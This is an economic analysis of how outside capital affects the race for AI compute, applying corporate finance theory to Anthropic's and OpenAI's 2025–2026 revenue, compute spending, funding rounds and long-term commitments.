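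In one of their examples, investors demand a return of 10% from a company with no debt. The company can borrow $100 at 4% for a project that yields 8%. The project adds $8 a year to the company's income, which investors value at $80, so the shareholders lose $20 even though the project yields more than the interest rate on the loan. They would lose just as much if the company used retained earnings, because they could have had the $100 as a dividend and invested it elsewhere. By this reasoning, the leader's own earnings are no cheaper than anyone else's capital.

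Even in perfect markets, however, investors would not necessarily pay for parity. In the worked example, the follower keeps $12 billion of the revenue from each gigawatt and pays $12.5 billion in rent, so more compute adds to its losses. The leader keeps $18 billion. If investors expected this difference to last, they would offer their money to the leader.

Investors who pay for the follower to match the leader's compute are therefore betting that its models will earn more in future. Suppose they put in the $135 billion over three years and the follower then earns as much per gigawatt as the leader. If it stopped growing at 14.9 gigawatts, it could return $82 billion a year to investors, or about $410 billion over five years. Ignoring interest, and assuming investors would lose everything if the follower failed to catch up, the bet is worth making if the chance of catching up is at least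 one in three.

In practice, investors provide money based on revenue that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres for Anthropic. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply. On the Dwarkesh Podcast earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said that recent funding rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic were enough to cover their compute for the year, even without any revenue.

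### Why outside money can cost more

Investors can't always tell which follower is promising. *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) gives the example of a company whose managers know more about it than investors do. The existing business is worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. A new project requires 100 and would add 20 to the company's value in the good case or 10 in the bad one. The company has no cash, so it would have to sell shares to fund it.

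Investors who don't know which case is true value the existing shares at the average, 115. If the managers know that the case is good and raise 100 by selling new shares at this price, the old shareholders keep 115/215 of a company worth 270, or about 144. They would have 150 if the company did nothing, so managers who act for them pass up a worthwhile project. Investors can work this out, so they take any sale of shares as a sign of the bad case and value the existing shares at 60.

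The company would go ahead in both cases if it had 100 in the bank. A leader with large internal funds has this advantage over a follower that must sell shares. A developer could try to persuade investors by showing them its research, but competitors would learn from it too.

The advantage matters less when the investment is very valuable. Myers and Majluf raised the project's value in the good case from 20 to 100, and the managers then sold shares in both cases. If compute will earn several times its cost, a developer should be willing to accept poor terms. Patel suggested that Anthropic would borrow at 20% to build its own capacity rather than rent from SpaceX at $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, interest on a $44 billion data centre would be $8.8 billion a year.

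If outside money does cost more, companies that use up their internal funds should cut investment when their sales fall. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, looked for this effect in 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. Of these companies, 49 paid out less than a tenth of their income as dividends in at least ten of those years, apparently because they needed the cash. With trends removed, the correlation between investment and cash flow was 0.92 among these 49 companies, but only 0.20 among the 334 that paid the highest dividends. The low-dividend companies look much like the developers in a self-financing model.

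Nine years later, Kaplan and Zingales, in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, went through the annual reports of the same 49 companies. They found that in 85% of company-years, the company could have invested more than it did. One of the 49, Hewlett-Packard, told its shareholders that funding itself had never held back its growth. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies with the easiest access to money. An AI developer's compute spending may therefore rise and fall with its revenue even if investors would give it more money. The offers it turned down and the terms it had to accept are better evidence of whether funding limits its spending.

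Kaplan and Zingales also described a simple model in which outside money gets more expensive as a company raises more of it. Some invented numbers illustrate how a follower in this model might close only part of the gap. Suppose the leader spends its $90 billion and stops, because one more dollar of compute would return only a dollar. The follower has the same opportunities but only $60 billion, so its next dollar would return $1.30. That return falls by one cent with each further billion it spends. Outside money costs $1.00 per dollar at first, and that cost rises by one cent with each billion raised. The follower stops after raising $15 billion, half of the $30 billion it needs to match the leader, because the next dollar would both cost and return $1.15.

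### A rival with a longer purse

An old theory of predatory pricing held that a rich company could cut its prices until a poorer rival ran out of money. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, explains that economists dropped the simple version because investors would keep funding a rival with good prospects. A price cut would also cost the larger company more, since it has more sales.

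Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, showed how the tactic can still work. Investors can't watch everything managers do, so they commit to cutting off funding if performance is poor. This keeps managers honest, but it also gives a rival a reason to hurt the company's performance. Investors can't tell whether the rival or the managers caused low profits. Even if they could, Bolton and Scharfstein argue, they couldn't write the distinction into a contract that a court would enforce. If investors were slower to cut funding, the rival would have less reason to attack, but the managers would also have less reason to perform well.

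Suppose the leader in the example cuts its prices by a quarter, the follower has to do the same, and neither gains any sales. If their other costs don't change, the leader's internal funds fall from $90 billion to $52.5 billion and the follower's from $60 billion to $35 billion. The follower now needs only $17.5 billion of outside capital to match the leader, because both can afford less. But it needs $27.5 billion to keep its 5 gigawatts, up from $2.5 billion, and has to raise it just after reporting much worse results. The leader is $10 billion short of the cost of 5 gigawatts and could cover that from savings.

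The leader can cause this without intending to. If it releases a better model and takes the follower's customers, the follower's investors see the same poor results and have better reason to leave.

### Three tests

Three questions help to judge whether outside capital cancels a real leader's advantage:

1. Is the amount enough? The figure to compare with the parity condition is the outside capital that the follower spends on compute in a year, rather than the size of its latest funding round.

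2. Does the money last? Rent falls due every year. If the follower in the worked example gets its money in years one and two but not in year three, it starts year four with two-thirds of the leader's compute. It then needs $149 billion to catch up, when it could have stayed level for $90 billion.

3. Does the money go to followers or to the leader? If both have the same *a*, outside capital narrows the gap only when the follower's share of it is larger than its share of their combined revenue, which is 40% in the first year of the example. If both raise $30 billion that year, the follower's budget goes from 67% to 75% of the leader's. If the leader raises $45 billion and the follower $15 billion, it drops to 56%.

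## Anthropic: from outside capital to the largest revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026. It published detailed accounts that autumn while preparing to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can see who paid for its compute both before and after it took the lead.

### Who paid for compute in 2025

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, and its operating loss reached $8.06 billion, according to Reuters' reading of a draft prospectus, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Operating expenses were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure, three times as much as in 2024.

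The other expenses, about $5.3 billion, exceeded revenue, so the share of revenue left for compute (*a* in the parity condition) was about −0.16. Part of the $5.3 billion was probably stock-based pay, which uses no cash, so *a* may have been slightly above zero on a cash basis. Either way, Anthropic could have bought almost no compute that year without investors' money.

Anthropic raised $3.5 billion from investors in March 2025 and another $13 billion in September. It ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for nearly three more years of compute at the 2025 rate.

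OpenAI reportedly spent about $17.2 billion on compute in 2025, so Anthropic spent just over 40% as much. *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $13 billion, and Anthropic's was about 35% of that. OpenAI was also spending investors' money, and Anthropic's outside capital raised its share of OpenAI's compute spending only a little above its share of OpenAI's revenue. Matching OpenAI's compute spending would have taken another $10 billion. Anthropic had that much in the bank by December, but most of the year's money had come in September, too late to buy much compute for 2025.

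### When the lead changed hands

Anthropic's quarterly sales first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which relayed figures from The Wall Street Journal. The table's quarterly revenue for OpenAI also comes from the Journal, as reported in 金融界's *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026). The annualised figures come from You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

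| Measure ($ billion) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.6 | about 13 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | 9 | about 21 |
| Annualised revenue, summer of 2026 | 65 (end of July) | over 40 (August) |

By annualised revenue, Anthropic probably overtook OpenAI slightly earlier, around the end of March or in April. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, to more than $27 billion by the end of March. OpenAI's was $25 billion in February, and its second-quarter sales were equivalent to about $27 billion a year.

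Measured over a full twelve months, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's later. Anthropic's revenue for the year to June 2026 was $19.7 billion. If OpenAI earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue in the second half of that year, its revenue for the same twelve months was about $21 billion, still slightly more than Anthropic's.

Differences in accounting don't seem to explain Anthropic's higher revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic had used OpenAI's old method and counted only 20% of the price of these sales instead of all of it, its second-quarter revenue would have been about $6.9 billion, still just above OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

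Dario Amodei had expected Anthropic to take longer to pass OpenAI in revenue. In a December 2025 interview quoted in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), he said that the most likely outcome was perhaps that it would do so "a year from now". He added that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

### Overtaking on a smaller compute budget

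In the worked example of the parity condition, the follower always earns a third less per gigawatt than the leader, so it needs more outside money every year and never gets ahead. Anthropic started from a similar position. In 2025 it earned about 63 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, while OpenAI earned about 76 cents.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute costs in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar, with $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of compute costs.

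金融界 reported that the market gives much of the credit to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OpenAI, meanwhile, was paying for compute for hundreds of millions of non-paying ChatGPT users, so part of its larger compute budget brought in no revenue, at least for now.

Anthropic needed outside capital to reach the largest revenue, since its customers paid for almost none of the compute it used in 2025. The capital kept Anthropic close enough to the frontier for a product to succeed, even without matching OpenAI's compute budget. That product then raised Anthropic's revenue above OpenAI's, although OpenAI had more revenue and a larger compute budget in 2025.

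One success is not enough to estimate how often such a bet pays off. Investors also funded developers that never overtook anyone, and Anthropic's case attracts attention because it worked. The case is better evidence that a developer can lose a revenue lead quickly than that outside capital will usually enable a rival to overtake the leader.

### Customers take over the bill

By 2026, customers were paying for Anthropic's current compute. The quarterly figures below combine the original prospectus with the third-quarter results that Anthropic added on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) details those results. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable costs.

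| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

In the second quarter, costs other than compute were about $5 billion, which left $6.6 billion of internal funds. That puts *a* at about 0.57, close to the 0.6 in the worked example and up from −0.16 the year before. Anthropic's staff and other costs had grown much more slowly than its revenue.

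Operating cash flow for the first half was $3.93 billion, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Adjusted operating profit was lower, at $1.62 billion. Much of the difference probably reflects interest on Anthropic's cash and the timing of payments, such as unpaid bills. Even by the lower figure, revenue from customers covered all of the company's cash costs, including compute.

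Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and Nolan noted that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges involved no cash, so the business was probably still funding its own operations.

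The self-financing assumption also requires compute spending to grow as fast as revenue, but Anthropic's grew much more slowly. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose from about $2 billion to $11.6 billion, while its compute spending rose from about $3 billion to $5.6 billion. If compute spending had kept pace with revenue, it would have reached nearly $17 billion.

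Anthropic then caught up quickly. Its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $5 billion excluding the donation charges. If all of that $5 billion went on compute, compute spending grew by nearly 90%, about twice as fast as revenue. Revenue and compute were reinforcing each other, but with a delay.

### Where the money went in 2026

Anthropic raised far more from investors in 2026 than it received from operations. It raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round in May and held its initial public offering (IPO) in November. According to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), it priced the shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million.

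The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the IPO had raised $93.5 billion in total, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven companies that supply chips, memory or cloud services, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

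The following table puts these sums together with the first-half accounts.

| Sources | $ billion | Uses | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, January to June | 3.9 | Capital expenditure, January to June | 0.5 |
| Series H, May | 65.0 | Added to cash and short-term investments, January to June | 101.7 |
| Other outside capital, January to June | 33.3 | Raised in November for later use | 117.6 |
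| New shares in the IPO, November | 91.6 | | |
| Non-voting shares sold to suppliers, November | 26.0 | | |
| **Total** | **219.8** | **Total** | **219.8** |

Cash from operations is what remained after Anthropic paid to rent compute. The $33.3 billion is the amount needed to explain the rise in Anthropic's cash from $20.3 billion to the $122 billion that Tully reported, assuming that all of the Series H money had arrived by the end of June. Most of that $33.3 billion must be the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February. The November figures do not subtract bankers' fees. The table leaves out what the business earned and spent after June, which was probably small compared with the other amounts.

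Outside capital makes up about 98% of the sources of funds, but Anthropic had spent hardly any of it on compute. In the first half, it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure and paid its compute rent from customer revenue. Shortly before the share sale, Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. That implies it had used $10 billion of investors' money in its first five years, or $19 billion if Tully's cash figure of $122 billion is the better measure.

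Anthropic was close to self-financing in 2026 if measured by the money it spent rather than the money it raised. It had raised well over $200 billion for compute it had not yet received.

### Commitments for later years

In the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that, under its main contracts, Anthropic owed $161.2 billion for chip leases connected to Broadcom, $111.1 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $31.4 billion to Microsoft by May 2033.

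These four make up the roughly 80% of the total that Anthropic either couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of usage. Most of the rest was for compute from xAI, which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice.

By November 2, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. The figure is higher partly because it uses a broader measure, but Anthropic was also making new commitments. Its commitment to Google's cloud had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

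The $895.4 billion total could be too high or too low. About $213.8 billion of spending depends on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or falls under contracts that can be terminated, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*.

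Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in commitments due within 12 months. That is slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, which must also cover staff and other costs. If *a* stays at 0.57, Anthropic needs revenue of about $122 billion over those 12 months to pay the commitments from internal funds. Revenue growth of 25% a quarter would be enough, which is about half the third quarter's rate but still extraordinary for a company of this size.

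The bill could also be larger. Anthropic pays SpaceX, xAI's owner, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end the contracts in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to spend $45.8 billion under longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, plus $4.3 billion under conditional or terminable arrangements. Keeping the SpaceX compute for that whole year would bring the total to about $87 billion. If SpaceX ended the contracts, Anthropic could lose this compute before the longer-term sites were ready to replace it.

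On September 30, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and the November sales raise that to about $264 billion before fees. This would cover the next 12 months of commitments almost four times, even if customers paid nothing, but less than a third of the full $895.4 billion, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic can therefore meet its near-term commitments without more growth, but it needs either growth or new investors to meet the rest. Its revenue is less certain than its bills, partly because five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

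Tully reported that Anthropic now also plans, in some cases, to buy the chips and pay to equip data centres that other companies operate, so its capital expenditure should rise steeply from its first-half level. The money from November would pay for about 2.7 gigawatts at $44 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings, or nearly four gigawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt for the computing hardware alone.

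Anthropic hopes this compute will help it build better AI as well as serve customers. Rijo reported that the company told investors future models may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Mowshowitz considers AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's investors are therefore paying for something close to the feedback loop in the takeoff models before there is revenue to support it.

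### Outside money that follows revenue

Anthropic's largest share sales, listed in the table below, show how investors responded as its revenue grew. Valuations include the money raised. Annualised revenue is four times the revenue of the quarter in which the sale took place, except for the November 2026 sale, which uses third-quarter revenue.

| Sale | Raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Share of company sold | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Raised per dollar of annualised revenue |
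|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 5.7% | 1.5 | $2.30 |
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 7.1% | 5.5 | $2.40 |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 7.9% | 18.9 | $1.60 |
| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 6.7% | 46.2 | $1.40 |
| November 2026 | 117.6 | about 1,500 | 7.8% | 67.8 | $1.70 |

In each round, Anthropic sold between 6% and 8% of the company. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 and nine times as much fourteen months later. The amount raised per dollar of revenue fell somewhat but stayed within a fairly narrow range while revenue grew about 45-fold.

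This is close to the looser form of the self-financing assumption in Dean's forecast, where investors give more to the developers that earn more. It differs from the strict form because Anthropic could spend much more than its customers paid it. But outside capital that grows with revenue strengthens the link between a developer's sales and its compute. This capital helped Anthropic catch up, and since the spring of 2026 it has added to Anthropic's advantage.

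A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a company trying to catch up. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's by an annualized $19.4 billion. If both companies could put 57% of their revenue into compute, OpenAI would need about $11 billion of outside capital a year to offset that lead. If Anthropic also spent its November money on compute over three years, OpenAI would need another $39 billion a year to match it. Nearly four-fifths of the roughly $50 billion a year OpenAI needed would then go towards matching the money from Anthropic's investors, and the rest towards offsetting its revenue lead.

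## OpenAI: buying compute ahead of revenue

OpenAI expects to use about $45 billion of outside money in 2026, not far below the $50 billion a year it may need to keep up with Anthropic. Even when it still led in revenue, its sales covered less than half of its costs.

### The 2025 accounts

The most reliable figures come from audited accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron saw and the Financial Times checked. Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The table adds 2024, from the same accounts, and the third quarter of 2026. The loss for that quarter is the Financial Times' figure, cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

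| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| Costs | 12.5 | 34.0 | 23.5 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 | 13.5 |
| Revenue as a share of costs | 30% | 38% | 43% |

Half of OpenAI's 2025 costs, or $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. Of this, $10.6 billion was for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely meant training models, and $6.0 billion was for serving customers. The Microsoft bill is only an approximate measure of compute, because it may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and it leaves out compute from other cloud companies.

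OpenAI's other costs came to $16.8 billion, more than its revenue. The share of revenue left for compute (*a* in the parity condition) was therefore about −0.29, lower than Anthropic's −0.16. On this measure, investors paid for all of OpenAI's compute and $3.7 billion of its other costs.

The cash figures look better. OpenAI's cash burn, its cash spending minus the cash its business brought in, was only $8 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. That implies cash spending of about $21 billion, of which revenue covered 62%. Some costs, such as stock-based pay, used no cash, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of the year. If investors covered the $8 billion, customers could have paid for at most about $9 billion of the Microsoft bill, or just over half.

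Some of that customer money came from OpenAI's own investors. SoftBank paid the company $867 million during the year and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together equal to 9% of revenue.

### Friar's case for buying early

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, defended this approach in a January 2026 essay, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She argued that compute produces revenue, and that with more compute OpenAI would have gained customers and income faster. As evidence, she cited the growth of compute and revenue since 2023. The last row of the table shows the ratio between them.

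| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Annualised revenue ($ billion) | 2 | 6 | over 20 |
| Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) | 10 | 10 | about 11 |

Compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, as Friar's argument predicts. But the numbers would look the same if rising revenue had led to more compute, because investors and cloud companies offer more to a developer whose sales are growing. Better algorithms could also have raised both by making the models more attractive to customers and investors.

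Ordering compute in advance makes the figures harder to interpret. If OpenAI's forecasts of demand were roughly right, compute and revenue would rise together even if an extra gigawatt would have earned nothing. The 2025 forecast was too low, as revenue beat OpenAI's internal target of $10 billion by 30%, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Either OpenAI also found more compute than it had planned for, or its sales depended less closely on compute than the joint rise suggests.

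Comparing developers is a better way to test whether compute brings in revenue than looking at one company over three years. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue on a smaller compute budget, so having more compute than a rival evidently doesn't guarantee having more revenue.

OpenAI's growth in 2026 was also uneven. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business had slowed in the first half of the year. Deutscher reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) that growth picked up after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Price cuts also helped. A better model needs compute for training and for serving its new users, so Friar could cite this as support. But the timing suggests that what OpenAI made with its compute mattered at least as much as how much compute it had.

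Her argument is strongest for compute that serves customers. If a developer has to limit usage because it lacks chips, more chips should bring in money almost immediately. OpenAI earned about $2.16 of revenue in 2025 for each dollar it owed Microsoft for serving customers. The larger sum it spent on research would pay off only if the resulting models sold well.

### Spending in 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). It sold about 14% of the company, roughly twice the share Anthropic sold in any of its large rounds. It raised $5.40 for every dollar of annualised first-quarter revenue, more than three times Anthropic's figure in February or May.

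OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly three times its 2025 bill from Microsoft. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). To burn $45 billion over the year, it would have to average nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

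In February, OpenAI expected to burn only $25 billion in 2026. It then sold more than it had forecast, and by December it had raised its 2026 revenue forecast from about $30 billion to $35 billion. The forecasts imply that its planned cash spending rose from $55 billion to $80 billion, which is $45 billion more than its expected revenue. Expected spending therefore rose by about five dollars for each extra dollar of expected revenue, whereas the self-financing assumption has them rising one for one. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to large compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

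OpenAI's losses grew more slowly than its sales in the third quarter. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The operating loss before stock-based pay rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Stock-based pay added $2.6 billion to the third-quarter loss, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

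OpenAI's long-term plans are much larger than its current budget. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, and one estimate from earlier in the year put the total cost of its compute deals through 2030 at about $750 billion. The $665 billion equals nearly 17 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue and are spread over a longer period.

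In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that its cash spending, including equipment purchases, would exceed its receipts by $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If it spends $600 billion to $750 billion on compute over those years, outside money will have to pay for 37% to 46% of that compute.

### Matching Anthropic in 2026

Neither company has published a full-year figure for its compute spending in 2026, so applying the parity condition requires ranges.

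Anthropic probably spent around $4 billion on compute in the first quarter. It spent about $5.6 billion in the second and perhaps $10.6 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter spending stays flat or grows by up to 50%, the total for the year is $31 billion to $36 billion. Almost none of this came from outside capital.

OpenAI's outside spending is its cash burn of $45 billion. If it spends the planned $50 billion on compute, its internal funds are only $5 billion, and *a* is 0.14. The higher burn suggests that compute may have cost more than planned. If OpenAI had Anthropic's second-quarter *a* of 0.57, it would have $20 billion of internal funds and could spend $65 billion on compute. These two cases give the range in the table.

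| 2026, $ billion | OpenAI's position at its weakest | OpenAI's position at its strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 36 | 31 |
| OpenAI's internal funds | 5 | 20 |
| Outside capital OpenAI needs for parity | 31 | 11 |
| Outside capital OpenAI expects to spend | 45 | 45 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 50 | 65 |

Even in the less favourable case, OpenAI spends about 45% more outside money than it needs to match Anthropic. OpenAI's outside capital has more than offset Anthropic's revenue advantage this year. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, but this has little effect on the result because the table compares spending on compute.

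Equal spending wouldn't necessarily mean equal compute. Anthropic has paid high prices for short-term capacity, so OpenAI's lead in gigawatts may be larger than its lead in dollars. But OpenAI has to serve far more free users, and some of its spending may also be for chips and sites it can't use until later.

OpenAI leads partly because Anthropic has so far spent little of its money. Anthropic's existing contracts imply compute spending of about $70 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $87 billion including SpaceX. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 and to triple its revenue to $105 billion. With that revenue, it could match Anthropic's range if *a* were between 0.29 and 0.45. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion, *a* would have to be between 0.43 and 0.67, and few developers could cut their other costs enough to reach the top of that range.

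To reach the $105 billion of revenue forecast for 2027, OpenAI would have to increase sales by about 30% every quarter from the nearly $13 billion it expects in the fourth quarter of 2026. Slower growth would mean less compute or more outside capital, which OpenAI found much harder to raise in the autumn than in March.

### The autumn 2026 round

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June and initially expected to list in 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, saying OpenAI needed to adjust to more capable AI and stricter safety requirements without the pressure of being newly public. At the end of the month, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was instead seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money.

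In early October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Some investors also objected to the price of the new shares. By October 22, OpenAI had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026, citing the Financial Times and CNBC). CNBC's sources still expected the round to raise up to $30 billion, led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue. OpenAI asked investors to sign by the end of the following week.

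OpenAI then lowered the target to about $20 billion. Investors wired the first $11 billion on November 6, and up to $9 billion more could follow, according to a Bloomberg report that Deutscher cites. Friar said soon afterwards that the round was still open. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a November 12 CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, but the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on December 1. The $15 billion may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

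By December, OpenAI had given investors more time to commit and moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Financial Times' report. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of his wealthy clients wanted to take part and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. OpenAI's previous rounds after the launch of ChatGPT had raised more than it expected, according to *万亿美元估值遭质疑！OpenAI选择推迟上市，并缩减融资规模* (金融界, 2026).

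The round fell short of OpenAI's hopes, although it valued the company nearly 50% higher than in March, and few companies have ever raised $11 billion privately. OpenAI also raised much less than Anthropic, which matters because the two compete for compute. Between February and May, OpenAI had raised 56% of the $217 billion that the two companies received from their large share sales. In the autumn, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion, and OpenAI's share of the combined total was only 11%, even if the $15 billion figure for its round is right.

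Over the whole year, OpenAI's share of the outside capital is about 39%, almost exactly its likely share of the two companies' combined revenue. If both eventually spend all this capital on compute, along with the same proportion of their revenue, outside capital will leave the ratio between their compute budgets roughly unchanged. It has favoured OpenAI so far because OpenAI is spending its share first.

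### Why investors held back

Demand may have been weak because investors were limiting how much capital they would provide to a developer with unusually large losses. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about 24 times Anthropic's, on much less revenue, and its cash burn for the year was well above its forecast. Investors had also just learned that its annualised revenue was lower than they had thought. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

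The other explanation is that investors became less keen on AI shares in general, which hurt OpenAI because it was raising money at the time. Technology shares fell that autumn. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion investors had first expected, and it then fell to about $1.4 trillion. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment improved, which suggests they at least partly blamed the market.

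A general fall in demand can't easily explain why Anthropic sold so many more shares in the same weeks, at a price above its initial range. But the comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because buyers in Anthropic's public offering could expect to sell their shares on the stock market, whereas OpenAI's investors would have to wait for a listing that the company had already postponed. Anthropic's sale may also have used up money that some investors would otherwise have put into OpenAI. The adviser's experience is also inconclusive, since he was comparing OpenAI with other AI developers' earlier funding rounds, when demand may have been stronger.

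Price probably explains more than either reading alone. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic sold shares at about 22 times. The two companies' revenue grew at almost the same rate that quarter, so recent growth didn't justify a higher multiple for OpenAI. A weaker market reduced what investors would pay for any AI developer, and OpenAI's losses made its higher price especially hard to defend.

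The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was unable to raise more. Selling $20 billion of shares would give new investors 1.6% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation and 2.0% at $1 trillion. Existing shareholders could easily have borne the extra dilution, although a lower price might have alarmed other investors or made the later listing harder. Any offers that OpenAI turned down would be better evidence, but it hasn't published them.

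OpenAI also plans to use debt to pay for its growth, although Dina notes that lenders charge it more because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

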